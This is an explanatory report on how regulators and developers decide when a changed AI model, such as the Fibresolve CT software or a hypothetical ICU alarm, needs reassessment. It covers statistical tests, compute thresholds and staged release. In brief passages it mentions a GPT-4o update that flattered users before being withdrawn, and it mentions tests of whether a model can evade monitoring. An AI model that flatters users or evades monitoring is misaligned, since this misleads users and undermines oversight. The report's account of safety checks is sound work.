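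If a version fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave that change out. It can retest only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. This prevents a company from repeating a test until it passes by chance. FDA warns that departing from the plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, which can lead to seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer does not depart from the plan by deciding not to make a planned change.

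The agency authorises a plan for a particular version of the device. If the manufacturer makes a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, it needs a new submission and has to establish the plan again. The agency wants a summary of the changes already made under the old plan but doesn't intend to review them again. Revising the plan usually requires a submission too.

### How many devices have plans

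*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts the number of learned medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised at fewer than 100 in 2018 and more than 1,247 by mid-2025. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for managing updates to medical models, puts it at over 1,500 by June 2026.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found documented change control plans for only a minority of the devices authorised in 2024. This is weak evidence of what manufacturers do now, because public summaries may omit some plans and the final guidance appeared only in December of that year. But it suggests that most makers of learned devices then had no pre-approved way to release a significant change to the weights or the architecture.

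### A vision transformer added under a plan

Fibresolve is software that reads chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised the first version together with a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which has a substantially different architecture.

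The first version used a group of convolutional networks that analysed only the scan. The second keeps them and adds a vision transformer, which divides the scan into patches and weighs how each relates to the others. The transformer also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The software combines the transformer's result with that of the convolutional networks. If any of these three patient details is missing, it uses the first version alone.

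The developers trained the transformer on the same group of patients as the first version. In China, the change would be an algorithm-driven update, usually a major one, because the structure and the inputs changed. Under the American plan, IMVARIA, Fibresolve's manufacturer, could make the change without a new submission.

To test the change, the researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation:

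| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| IPF patients correctly flagged, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly cleared, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The plan allowed a loss of up to ten percentage points in each measure. Sensitivity rose by an estimated 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1), so the new version passed on that measure. It also passed on specificity, the share of patients without IPF whom it correctly cleared.

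The paper also gives a McNemar p-value of 1.00, but that test compared how often each version flagged a patient (63 times for both), not how accurate each was. The versions disagreed about ten patients, and the published totals imply that the second was right about eight of them and wrong about two. McNemar's exact test on right and wrong answers, as described earlier for negative flips, gives a p-value of about 0.11, which is still not significant.

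The published intervals also imply that the two negative flips were one patient with IPF whom the first version had caught and one without IPF whom it had cleared. Two cases are too few to show whether the new architecture has a systematic weakness.

The evidence is weaker than 300 patients might suggest, for two reasons. First, 29 of them had no breathing measurements, so the second version repeated the first version's answer for those patients. Only the other 271, 75 of them with IPF, tested the new part. Second, the company had used this test set before. None of its patients were in the training data, but FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent repeated use from biasing a test. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that theirs wasn't an independent validation. They are right that comparing versions on a fixed set of confirmed cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical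 study for every revision, but the set becomes less informative each time developers use its results to guide their work.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, most software that helps to diagnose patients needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI. These cover many medical devices, but weren't due to apply to them before August 2027.

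Manufacturers often turn to MDCG 2020-3 for a list of significant changes. This guidance document comes from the group of national authorities that coordinates the device rules. As *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, it covers only devices that remain on sale under certificates from before the current regulation. Its software flowchart includes a modified architecture and a changed algorithm. "Architecture" there refers to software in general, and retraining could arguably count as changing the algorithm. For devices with newer certificates, manufacturers manage changes through their quality systems, under the supervision of the notified body.

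This leaves much to the judgement of individual notified bodies. In a questionnaire on AI devices, European notified bodies said that a device that keeps learning in use can't be certified unless its maker ensures it stays within the limits of its validation. This position distinguishes locked models from continuously learning ones, but doesn't determine whether a locked model with new weights needs less scrutiny than one with new layers.

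Under the AI Act, a provider needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined in advance and included in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. The test doesn't mention architecture or weights.

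The exception resembles an American plan, but the Act doesn't specify how much detail the advance description needs. The maker of the nodule detector might write that it will retrain the network every year and keep sensitivity above 90%. The Act doesn't make clear whether the maker must also specify the data, the architecture and the statistical tests. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that no EU instrument is yet equivalent to the American plan, and note that the EU rules are binding law, whereas the FDA document is advice. The coordination group and the EU's AI Board have begun to address the overlap between the two laws in joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6.

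Even if the EU AI Act exempted a planned architecture change from a new assessment, the manufacturer would still have to satisfy its notified body under the EU medical device rules.

The United Kingdom has supported the idea of change control plans without distinguishing architecture changes from weight updates. In 2023 its regulator, the MHRA, joined the FDA and Health Canada in setting out five principles in *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The changes in a plan should stay within the device's original intended use, and the manufacturer should be able to detect a change that misses its performance criteria and stop or reverse it. The regulators also want manufacturers to check that individual and cumulative changes remain appropriate over time. They leave each country to decide how to put plans into practice.

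### The rules compared

| Regime | Retraining the old network on added data | Replacing the architecture | Approval of planned changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2019 review points | Approval if performance differs significantly from the last registration | Usually needs approval | No provision |
| United States, without a plan | Submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Same test | Does not apply |
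| United States, with a plan | No submission if the plan covers the change and the results meet its criteria | Same, with a justification for each specific modification | Yes, with the device |
| EU device rules | Depends on the quality system and the notified body | Same | No equivalent of the American plan |
| EU AI Act | New assessment if the modification is substantial | Same | Yes, but the necessary detail is unclear |
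| UK, 2023 principles | No separate treatment | No separate treatment | Supported in principle |

Only the Chinese rules usually require new approval when the model's structure changes. A manufacturer can therefore predict whether it will need approval before it spends money on training and testing. The main drawback is that the rules also cover changes with no effect on patients, such as the duplicated hidden unit. The word "usually" allows some exceptions, but the 2019 text doesn't explain how to qualify for one.

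Under the American plan, the agency reviews the intended change and the test together in advance, and the manufacturer later applies the test itself. An architecture change can then reach patients as quickly as a weight update if the advance review covered it. Safety depends heavily on whether the test can detect a worse version, and both the Chinese and American approaches rely on statistics for this.

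### What a significance test misses in a small sample

Under China's rule for data-driven updates, a manufacturer can treat an update as minor if testing finds no statistically significant difference in performance between the versions. But a test with too few patients can miss a real difference.

The Fibresolve figures show how large a loss could go unnoticed. Suppose a data-driven update had been tested on the same 83 IPF patients and had flagged 23 of them instead of 34. Sensitivity would have fallen from 41% to 28%, a loss of almost a third of the correct detections. If the manufacturer compared the two percentages as though they came from separate groups of patients, the p-value would be about 0.07, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

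Comparing the versions patient by patient is more likely to detect a loss, but it can still miss a serious one. If the new version missed five IPF patients whom the old one had caught and caught no new ones, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.06, so the update would count as minor even though sensitivity had fallen by six percentage points.

A non-inferiority test requires the manufacturer to show that any loss is smaller than the margin. In the last example, the estimated loss is 6.0 points, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 10.3, by a standard approximation. The update fails because that exceeds Fibresolve's ten-point margin. The same data would allow release without approval under the Chinese rule but prevent release under the American plan.

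The two tests also respond differently to sample size. Suppose there were only 20 IPF patients, and the new version missed one patient the old version had caught but caught one the old version had missed. Sensitivity would be unchanged, so a significance test would find no difference. The update would still fail a non-inferiority test, because the data are compatible with a loss of more than 11 points. A manufacturer that wants to avoid an application therefore has a reason to test fewer patients under a significance test and more under a non-inferiority test.

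A very large sample creates the opposite problem for the Chinese rule. If a manufacturer tested each version on a separate set of 20,000 patients with the disease, an increase in sensitivity from 90.0% to 90.6% would be statistically significant, so this slight improvement would count as a major update. A manufacturer with little test data could therefore release a worse model without approval, while one with extensive data would need approval to release a better model.

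The regulator could reduce this problem by counting an update as minor only if the manufacturer has ruled out a performance loss larger than an agreed margin. Small improvements would then count as minor, and testing on a small sample would no longer make an update more likely to qualify. The regulator's review points already recommend non-inferiority designs for clinical trials and require a clinical basis for the margin. They also call for a statistically calculated sample size in third-party databases used to validate software.

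Afdideh and colleagues observe that neither American nor European rules specify what level of performance is acceptable, so someone still has to choose the margin. In a demonstration with a model that predicts sepsis, they allowed sensitivity to fall by up to 1.5 percentage points from the first version. Their software sent one retrained version for clinical review because its sensitivity had dropped from 72.3% to 70.2%, though this was still above the absolute minimum. In the next round it approved a version with a sensitivity of 69.7%, which seems inconsistent with a fixed limit. They call their thresholds illustrative and say that real ones need a proper hazard analysis.

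Fibresolve's margin of ten points is much wider. The first version found 41% of the IPF patients in the test, so a version that found only 31% would have lost about a quarter of the correct detections. The company had to show that the true loss was less than ten points, so the loss measured in the test had to be smaller still. Even so, a new version that missed four of the 34 patients the first had found, and found no others, would probably have passed. Whether that is acceptable depends on what would happen to those four patients, for instance whether their doctors would order a biopsy anyway or delay treatment because the software had found nothing.

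## Deciding when a changed general-purpose model must be assessed again

Fibresolve's maker could compare the two versions because it had both. But many products now rely on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that another company supplies over the internet. The supplier can replace the weights, the architecture or the surrounding software overnight, and the product maker may see only a new version number, or nothing at all.

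*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a tool that ranks job applicants. Its vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Whether the tool then needs a new assessment under the EU's AI Act depends largely on whether the vendor anticipated such a change in the original assessment.

The effects can also reach products that nobody has changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate the risks of surgery and another, from a different vendor, to warn staff when patients on the ward get worse. The ward program uses tighter alarm thresholds for patients the first program rates as high-risk. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients under a plan declared in advance, so the model probably doesn't need a new assessment. But if the recalibration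 moves some patients to a lower risk class, the ward program will warn about them later than before.

### The EU's test for modified models

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread widely through society. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these duties to changed models. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

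The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities, and counts any later change by the original developer as work on the same model. The developer must still keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk, with more thorough checks before key decisions.

A company that changes another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's practical indicator of such a change is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The company counts as a provider if its modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies will become providers in this way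 only in exceptional circumstances.

Neither test depends on architecture, as a few hypothetical changes show:

| Change | Made by the original developer | Made by a customer who sells the result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-train again from random weights, with the same architecture | New model | Customer is a provider |
| Fine-tune briefly on clinical letters | Same model | Customer is not a provider |
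| Delete several layers without retraining | Same model | Customer is probably not a provider |
| Train further, with half the original compute | Same model | Customer is a provider |

### A fine-tuning run in numbers

For many language models, the Commission accepts the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The company makes three passes over 50 million tokens of clinical letters, for a total of 150 million tokens.

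- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁸) = 7.2 × 10¹⁸

The fine-tuning takes a hundred-thousandth of the original compute. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so it cancels out, and the company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The Commission allows estimates to be off by 30%, but an error of that size would not change the result here.

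A company that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. For the model in the example, the fixed threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²², roughly a seventh of the threshold based on the model's actual compute. The fine-tuning run would still be thousands of times too small to reach even the fixed threshold.

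Much smaller training runs can also change a model's behaviour widely. The insecure-code experiment described earlier used 6,000 examples. If each were 500 tokens long, training this model on all of them once would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one five-millionth of the operations used in its original training. Some damaging changes need no training, such as setting one of a language model's critical weights to zero.

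The method of counting compute creates other gaps. A distilled model's total excludes the compute used to train the larger model, although some of the larger model's abilities may carry over. When two models' weights are averaged, however, the compute used to train both counts. If each was trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the averaged model's total would exceed 10²⁵, the level above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, without any further training.

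The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and currently expects few modifications to reach the threshold. The rule can be defended on the grounds that it decides who takes on a provider's legal duties, and imposing those on every hospital that fine-tunes a model would make little sense. But falling below the threshold is not evidence that the modified model is safe, so the company in the example still has to test it for its own product.

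### Updated reports and "similarly safe" models

Developers can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer goes through the full risk process before releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one.

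The developer records the results in a model report and must update it if it learns of good reasons to think its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Such reasons could include a material change in capabilities, a new way of using the model or a serious incident. If the developer is making the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before release. The need for reassessment therefore depends mainly on the model's capabilities and effects. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the EU's AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that analysis of how people use a model can also feed into the risk assessment.

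Under the Code, a developer can avoid some of the work, including evaluation by independent outsiders, by showing that a model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this judgement rests on comparable benchmark results and other similar characteristics, such as architecture. Developers usually have that information only about their own models. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them.

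This is reasonable for risks that depend on ability. If the large model can't help someone make a biological weapon, a smaller related model with lower scores probably can't either. It is weaker for faults in behavior, because models with the same architecture can match on a benchmark and behave differently elsewhere, as the retrained image classifiers did. A product maker can't infer from a "similarly safe" finding that the new model will read the maker's documents as well as the old one did.

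### California's rule

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models. According to the National Law Review, these are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the most demanding duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

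The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers have to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description. Compute determines which models the law covers, and each large developer then sets its own criteria for substantial modification, which could be based on architecture, capability or anything else it can justify.

The law also addresses larger harms than most safety cases do. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident, or to over $1 billion in damage. An update that made a model misread drug doses in one hospital product could kill a patient and still fall far short of that definition.

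### Developers' own triggers

Leading developers first used both compute and time as triggers for reassessment. In May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute accounts for both the number of training operations and the efficiency of the training method, so tripling the operations and doubling the efficiency is a sixfold increase. In October 2024, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment when a model's results in risky subjects suggested a fourfold increase in effective compute over the last model assessed in full, or when six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated.

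OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied more on capability and effect. It covered every new frontier model the company planned to release, incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes in how people could use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, that made the earlier reports no longer applicable. OpenAI has since set out how its safety work fits the EU Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

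None of the three triggers depended on a change of architecture. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone relying on one needs to check the version that applied when the supplier released the model. The documents also deal mostly with severe risks, so they don't stop a supplier from releasing an update that makes the model worse at a customer's task.

### Why compute is a weak guide to capability

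*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives evidence against using training compute to decide when a changed model must be reassessed. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If Kaplan's figures count compute in the same way, most of those models fall outside the definition, and a change would bring one under the law only if it raised the total above that threshold.

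Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, comes after pre-training and can greatly improve a model without affecting that number. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison, which uses Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

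| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. These figures are also evidence against relying on architecture, because reinforcement learning adjusts weights without needing a new architecture. A rule that reserved close scrutiny for new architectures could therefore let some of the largest gains in capability through as routine updates.

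Kaplan would instead combine several checks, including capability benchmarks run after all the training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the company. These checks need a trained model, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts. Compute is therefore useful for deciding when to schedule an assessment, though it can't show that one is unnecessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the European Commission's own thresholds among that year's priorities, so they may change.

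Capability benchmarks also miss some regressions. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a model can improve at mathematics while getting worse at the one task a product needs.

### When the supplier discloses only a version number

A product maker can start by pinning the version, which means requesting a specific dated release instead of whichever one the supplier currently recommends. Pinning usually keeps the weights and architecture the same, but the supplier may still change the server software, the safety filters or the hidden instructions that accompany each request. Suppliers also retire old releases, so pinning only postpones the move to a different model.

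The maker therefore needs a way to detect unannounced changes. It could send the same 150 questions every day and count how many decisions differ from those in a stored set of answers. Suppose about 1% differ even when nothing has changed, because of how the server groups requests. An alarm set at five or more differences would go off by chance on about 2% of days, or once every eight weeks. If a change raised the share to 5%, the alarm would have an 87% chance of catching it on the first day. These figures assume that the answers vary independently. The test would miss a change that affected only a rare kind of request, unless the questions included that kind.

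When a new version of the model arrives, the product's maker should run it alongside the old one on labelled cases from the product, examine the negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) and repeat the timing tests. The maker can't see the model's structure, so it has to assume that the architecture may have changed. It should also test the whole product, because the prompts, thresholds and checks around the model all suit the old version.

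The maker can make that comparison only while the old version is still running, so it has reason to settle the terms of access by contract. It could ask for notice of any change to the weights, architecture, number format, filters or default instructions, and for access to the old version until it has finished its own tests. If those tests take 70 days and the supplier gives 60 days' notice, the maker will have to release a version it hasn't finished testing or switch the function off. A small customer may not be able to get better terms, and should then have a fallback that doesn't use the model.

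European law requires a supplier to keep documentation up to date for companies that build products on its model, unless the model is open-source and has no systemic risk. Those companies can complain to the AI Office about infringements. They also have their own duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to recruitment tools from December 2027 and to products such as medical devices from August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a new underlying model counts as such a change, a supplier's update could bring an older product under the Act.

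A maker that can't accept these conditions can run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. It can then check the files by their hashes, inspect the architecture and decide when to update. It also becomes responsible for the server software, for security fixes and for finding out when the model no longer suits its users.

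## Worked case: retraining and replacing the network in a hospital alarm

The FDA's guidance on change control plans includes a hypothetical intensive-care alarm. The software reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen from the bedside monitor, and sounds an alarm when a learned model detects a pattern that appears as patients become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real events it catches) within a fixed margin of the original device's.

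The scenario uses letters for the sensitivity and the margin. The alarm's figures and two updates described here are invented. Update A retrains the same convolutional network on recordings from more hospitals. Update B replaces the network with a transformer trained on those recordings. The original version caught 1,380 of 1,500 test events (92%), with one event per patient. The manufacturer will accept a drop in sensitivity of up to two percentage points, or 30 more missed events in a test of this size. Suppose both updates reduce false alarms as planned, so that the decision depends on sensitivity.

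### Tracing the changes

For A, the change record lists a new weight file and new training data. The structure, converter, input scaling and alarm threshold stay the same. For B, nearly every entry except the hardware changes.

*CRISP-PCCP* (Pechmann, Potdevin and colleagues, 2024) describes a routine for the next step. The manufacturer describes the change precisely, then goes through every task in the model's development and explains either what will change, where and why, or why nothing will. It returns to earlier tasks if it discovers side effects, and finally reassesses the risks. Having to justify each "no change" is useful for A, because it is easy to assume that retraining doesn't affect the rest of the device. For example, the alarm threshold stays the same, but the new weights may produce a different range of scores.

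Both updates invalidate the old sensitivity results, and update B also invalidates the timing measurements and the rationale for the model type. Neither network is small enough for a proof that covers every possible signal, so the new evidence about behaviour has to come from tests.

### Testing sensitivity, overall and by patient group

The engineers run the original and each update on the same 1,500 events. Suppose an update misses b events that the original caught and catches c events that the original missed. With n events in total, the change in sensitivity is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (c − b)²/n)/n. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The update passes if the lower end is above −2 percentage points.

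Update A newly misses 30 events and newly catches 33. Its sensitivity rises by 3/1,500, or 0.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.53 points. The lower end of the interval is 0.2 − 1.04, or about −0.8 points, so A passes. Before the test, the manufacturer also decided to apply the same margin to patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, who account for 200 of the events.

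| Update and patients | Newly missed | Newly caught | Change in points | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all 1,500 events | 30 | 33 | +0.2 | −0.8 to 1.2 | Pass |
| B, all 1,500 events | 50 | 60 | +0.7 | −0.7 to 2.0 | Pass |
| A, 200 events with atrial fibrillation | 12 | 2 | −5.0 | −8.6 to −1.4 | Fail |
| B, 200 events with atrial fibrillation | 3 | 5 | +1.0 | −1.8 to 3.8 | Pass |

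Among the other 1,300 events, A newly catches 31 and newly misses 18, which raises sensitivity by one percentage point. Retraining has made the alarm better for most patients and worse for those with atrial fibrillation, perhaps because the added hospitals treat few of them. The manufacturer can't release A, although A changed only the weights and its overall sensitivity rose slightly. B has more negative flips than A, 50 against 30, but they aren't concentrated among patients with atrial fibrillation.

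A manufacturer that had set only an overall margin would have released A. The FDA's questions for a change control plan include which high-risk subgroups the manufacturer needs to evaluate. The manufacturer should answer this before the test, because searching through dozens of groups afterwards will turn up some that look worse by chance, and someone who wants to release the update can leave out the group that failed.

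In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) require an update to pass a test in every group, and keep the old version if it fails in any. They show that the test in each group doesn't have to become stricter as the number of groups grows, because a harmful update would have to pass in the group it harms, and the chance of that is already limited.

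They compare the non-inferiority rule with one that blocks an update only if some group shows a statistically significant loss. In one simulation with 32 groups of 512 cases each, the update lost 2.2 points in one group, above the limit of 2. The significance rule allowed the update in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule allowed it in 2.6%. With a single group, the significance rule allowed the harmful update in 92.7% of trials. Correcting the significance rule for the number of groups makes it more lenient.

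The stricter rule also rejects good updates. Zhang and colleagues kept the old version in every run of an experiment on real digit images because they had too little data to certify a new one. The alarm has the same problem. If B were exactly as good as the original for patients with atrial fibrillation, and disagreed with it on 4% of their events, its chance of passing with 200 events would be only about one in three. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 1,050 events.

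B's pass in this group is also fragile. It rests on eight disagreements, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an ordinary normal interval, like the one used here, doesn't guarantee the stated error rate in a finite sample. Tango's score interval, which is usually more reliable when there are few disagreements, has a lower end of about −2.2 for the same data, so B would narrowly fail. The manufacturer has to choose the method before it sees the results. B passes by the chosen method, but an assessor would have good reason to ask for more events from this group before full release.

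### What the redesign still needs

The sensitivity test replays recordings and waits for each answer, so it can't show whether B is fast enough. Suppose one server analyses 20 beds once a second. The original network takes 30 milliseconds per bed, or 0.6 seconds of work every second. B takes 60 milliseconds, or 1.2 seconds of work, so the server would fall steadily behind. After an hour, it would be analysing signals that were ten minutes old. The hospital could buy a faster server. The manufacturer could instead set the server to analyse each bed every two seconds, but would then have to measure sensitivity again.

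The monitor also has to change, because the original device detects a loose sensor partly from a value inside the convolutional network, and the transformer has no such value. Engineers have to design a new check and test it on recordings of loose sensors.

Rereading the hazard analysis shows that a patient who has just arrived, or has just returned from a scan, would have no working alarm for ten minutes, because B needs that long a stretch of signals before it can give a result. The original network needs only 30 seconds. The test didn't reveal this problem because every recording started at least an hour before the event. The manufacturer could run the original network until B is ready, but then the server would have to run both networks.

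A would have needed much less of this work. Its timing is unchanged, but the engineers would still have had to recheck the loose-sensor monitor against the new weights.

Once B meets these requirements, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission only if the authorised plan covers this change of architecture. A has failed the plan's criteria, so the manufacturer does not release it.

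### Running the new version silently

Before B sounds any alarms, the manufacturer can run it on live patients with its output hidden from staff. Hospitals already do this when they introduce AI systems, under names such as silent deployment and shadow mode. An NHS project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* first ran its software without showing radiologists the results, then used the findings to configure the system and prepare its safety case. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, of a model that predicts how long patients will stay. Researchers stored its predictions for 1,052 admissions where clinicians couldn't see them, then compared them with the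 actual lengths of stay.

Both projects tested a model that was new to the hospital, not an update to one in use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy and oversee AI, cites a 2026 study by Tikhomirov and others that found no formal guidance for silent evaluation in healthcare. The manufacturer therefore has to decide for itself how long to run B and what result would count as a pass.

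The length depends on how often patients become unstable. A 20-bed unit with ten such events a week would take almost three years to produce another 1,500, and ten such units would take 15 weeks. Those 15 weeks would include about 200 events in patients with atrial fibrillation, enough to double the evidence for that group but still well short of 1,050.

Clinicians only need to review the cases where the two versions disagree. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, points out that when both versions give the same answer, the case can't affect the difference between them, whatever the right answer was. If the versions disagree less often than the margin allows, the new one can't be worse by more than the margin, and nobody needs to review any cases. B disagreed with the original on 110 of the 1,500 events (7.3%), which is too often to skip the review.

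In Balachandran's tests on replayed data, the method cleared 56% of harmless updates without review. When it did need review, it typically took 327 labelled cases, compared with 2,906 for random sampling. The results remain valid no matter how often engineers check them. However, the method assumes that cases are independent, so the manufacturer should count events, not readings. Reviewing disagreements between the two versions also can't measure sensitivity itself, because that requires finding the events both versions missed.

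Silent running has another weakness in a device that prompts treatment. If the original alarm sounds and a nurse treats the patient, the signals may return to normal before B would have reacted. B then appears to have missed an event that it might have detected 30 seconds later. Reviewers need to check when each alarm sounded as well as whether it did. The trial also can't show how staff would respond to B's alarms, because nobody hears them.

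### Staged release and stopping rules

The manufacturer next switches B on in two units while the original runs silently beside it. After installation, engineers play a recorded event through each bed's connection to check that the alarm sounds. This check would immediately expose a wrong cable setting or a missing file. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will verify critical safety features such as alarms after an update.

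Slower problems need a numerical rule. Two units would have about 160 events in eight weeks, and at the 92.7% sensitivity measured in the test, B should miss about 12 of them. The manufacturer might decide to stop if the number of misses reaches 18. B would trigger this rule about 5% of the time if it performed as expected, and about two times in three if its sensitivity had fallen to 88%. Staff can check the count every day without raising the rate of false stops, because a count that reaches 18 early would still be at least 18 at the end.

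Smaller losses take much longer to detect. The table shows roughly how many events the manufacturer would need for an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 92%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm about the update:

| Fall in sensitivity | Events needed | One unit | Twenty units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points, all patients | 1,220 | 2.3 years | 6 weeks |
| Five points, atrial fibrillation only | 213 | 3 years | 8 weeks |

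The second row shows the fault in update A. Monitoring across 20 units would probably reveal it within about two months, by which time the alarm would have missed about 11 more events than the original would have. A single hospital would probably not notice it for years. Monitoring therefore can't replace the subgroup test, and a manufacturer that releases different versions to different hospitals makes faults harder to find.

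Running the original silently lets engineers keep comparing the versions event by event, so they can detect a fall from fewer events. If the versions disagreed on 4.2% of events, as the original and A did, engineers would need about 650 events to detect a two-point fall, instead of 1,220. These calculations assume that staff record every event, including those the alarm missed. A unit that learns of events mainly from the alarm will overestimate the alarm's sensitivity.

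False alarms are easier to monitor because there are more of them. If a unit normally has 100 a day, a rise to 120 would be clear within a few days. Such a rise would also be a reason to stop, since nurses who hear too many false alarms may respond more slowly to real ones.

The manufacturer should be able to halt the release before a numerical limit is crossed. Some expert testers voiced doubts about a GPT-4o update before OpenAI released it, and OpenAI later withdrew it. A chatbot isn't a safety-critical device, but the manufacturer should take similar warnings about the alarm seriously. A senior nurse's report that B reacts strangely to patients on a certain drug should be enough to pause the next stage while someone investigates. Published experience from hospitals is limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire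 models in routine use.

### Going back to the old version

The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants in the February 2026 workshop wanted change control plans to define when a rollback would happen, how the manufacturer would manage versions, and how it would tell users. These views are not the British regulator's policy.

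Reversing A would have meant reloading the old weights and any monitor settings that had changed. Reversing B means restoring the old network, its loose-sensor monitor and its software libraries, and making sure they still run on the server. The manufacturer should store all of this as one tested package, because nobody has assessed the old network with B's monitor. Running the original silently during the rollout also shows that the old version still works.

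Sometimes the old version is also unsafe, for instance if a new type of sensor confuses both networks. The hospital then has to switch off the learned alarm and rely on the bedside monitor's simpler limits. The workshop's participants warned that returning to work without AI may be unrealistic once staffing and workflows depend on it. A unit that has reduced its bedside checks because of the alarm would need extra nurses at short notice, so the hospital should arrange for them before releasing B.

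### When the test set stops being independent

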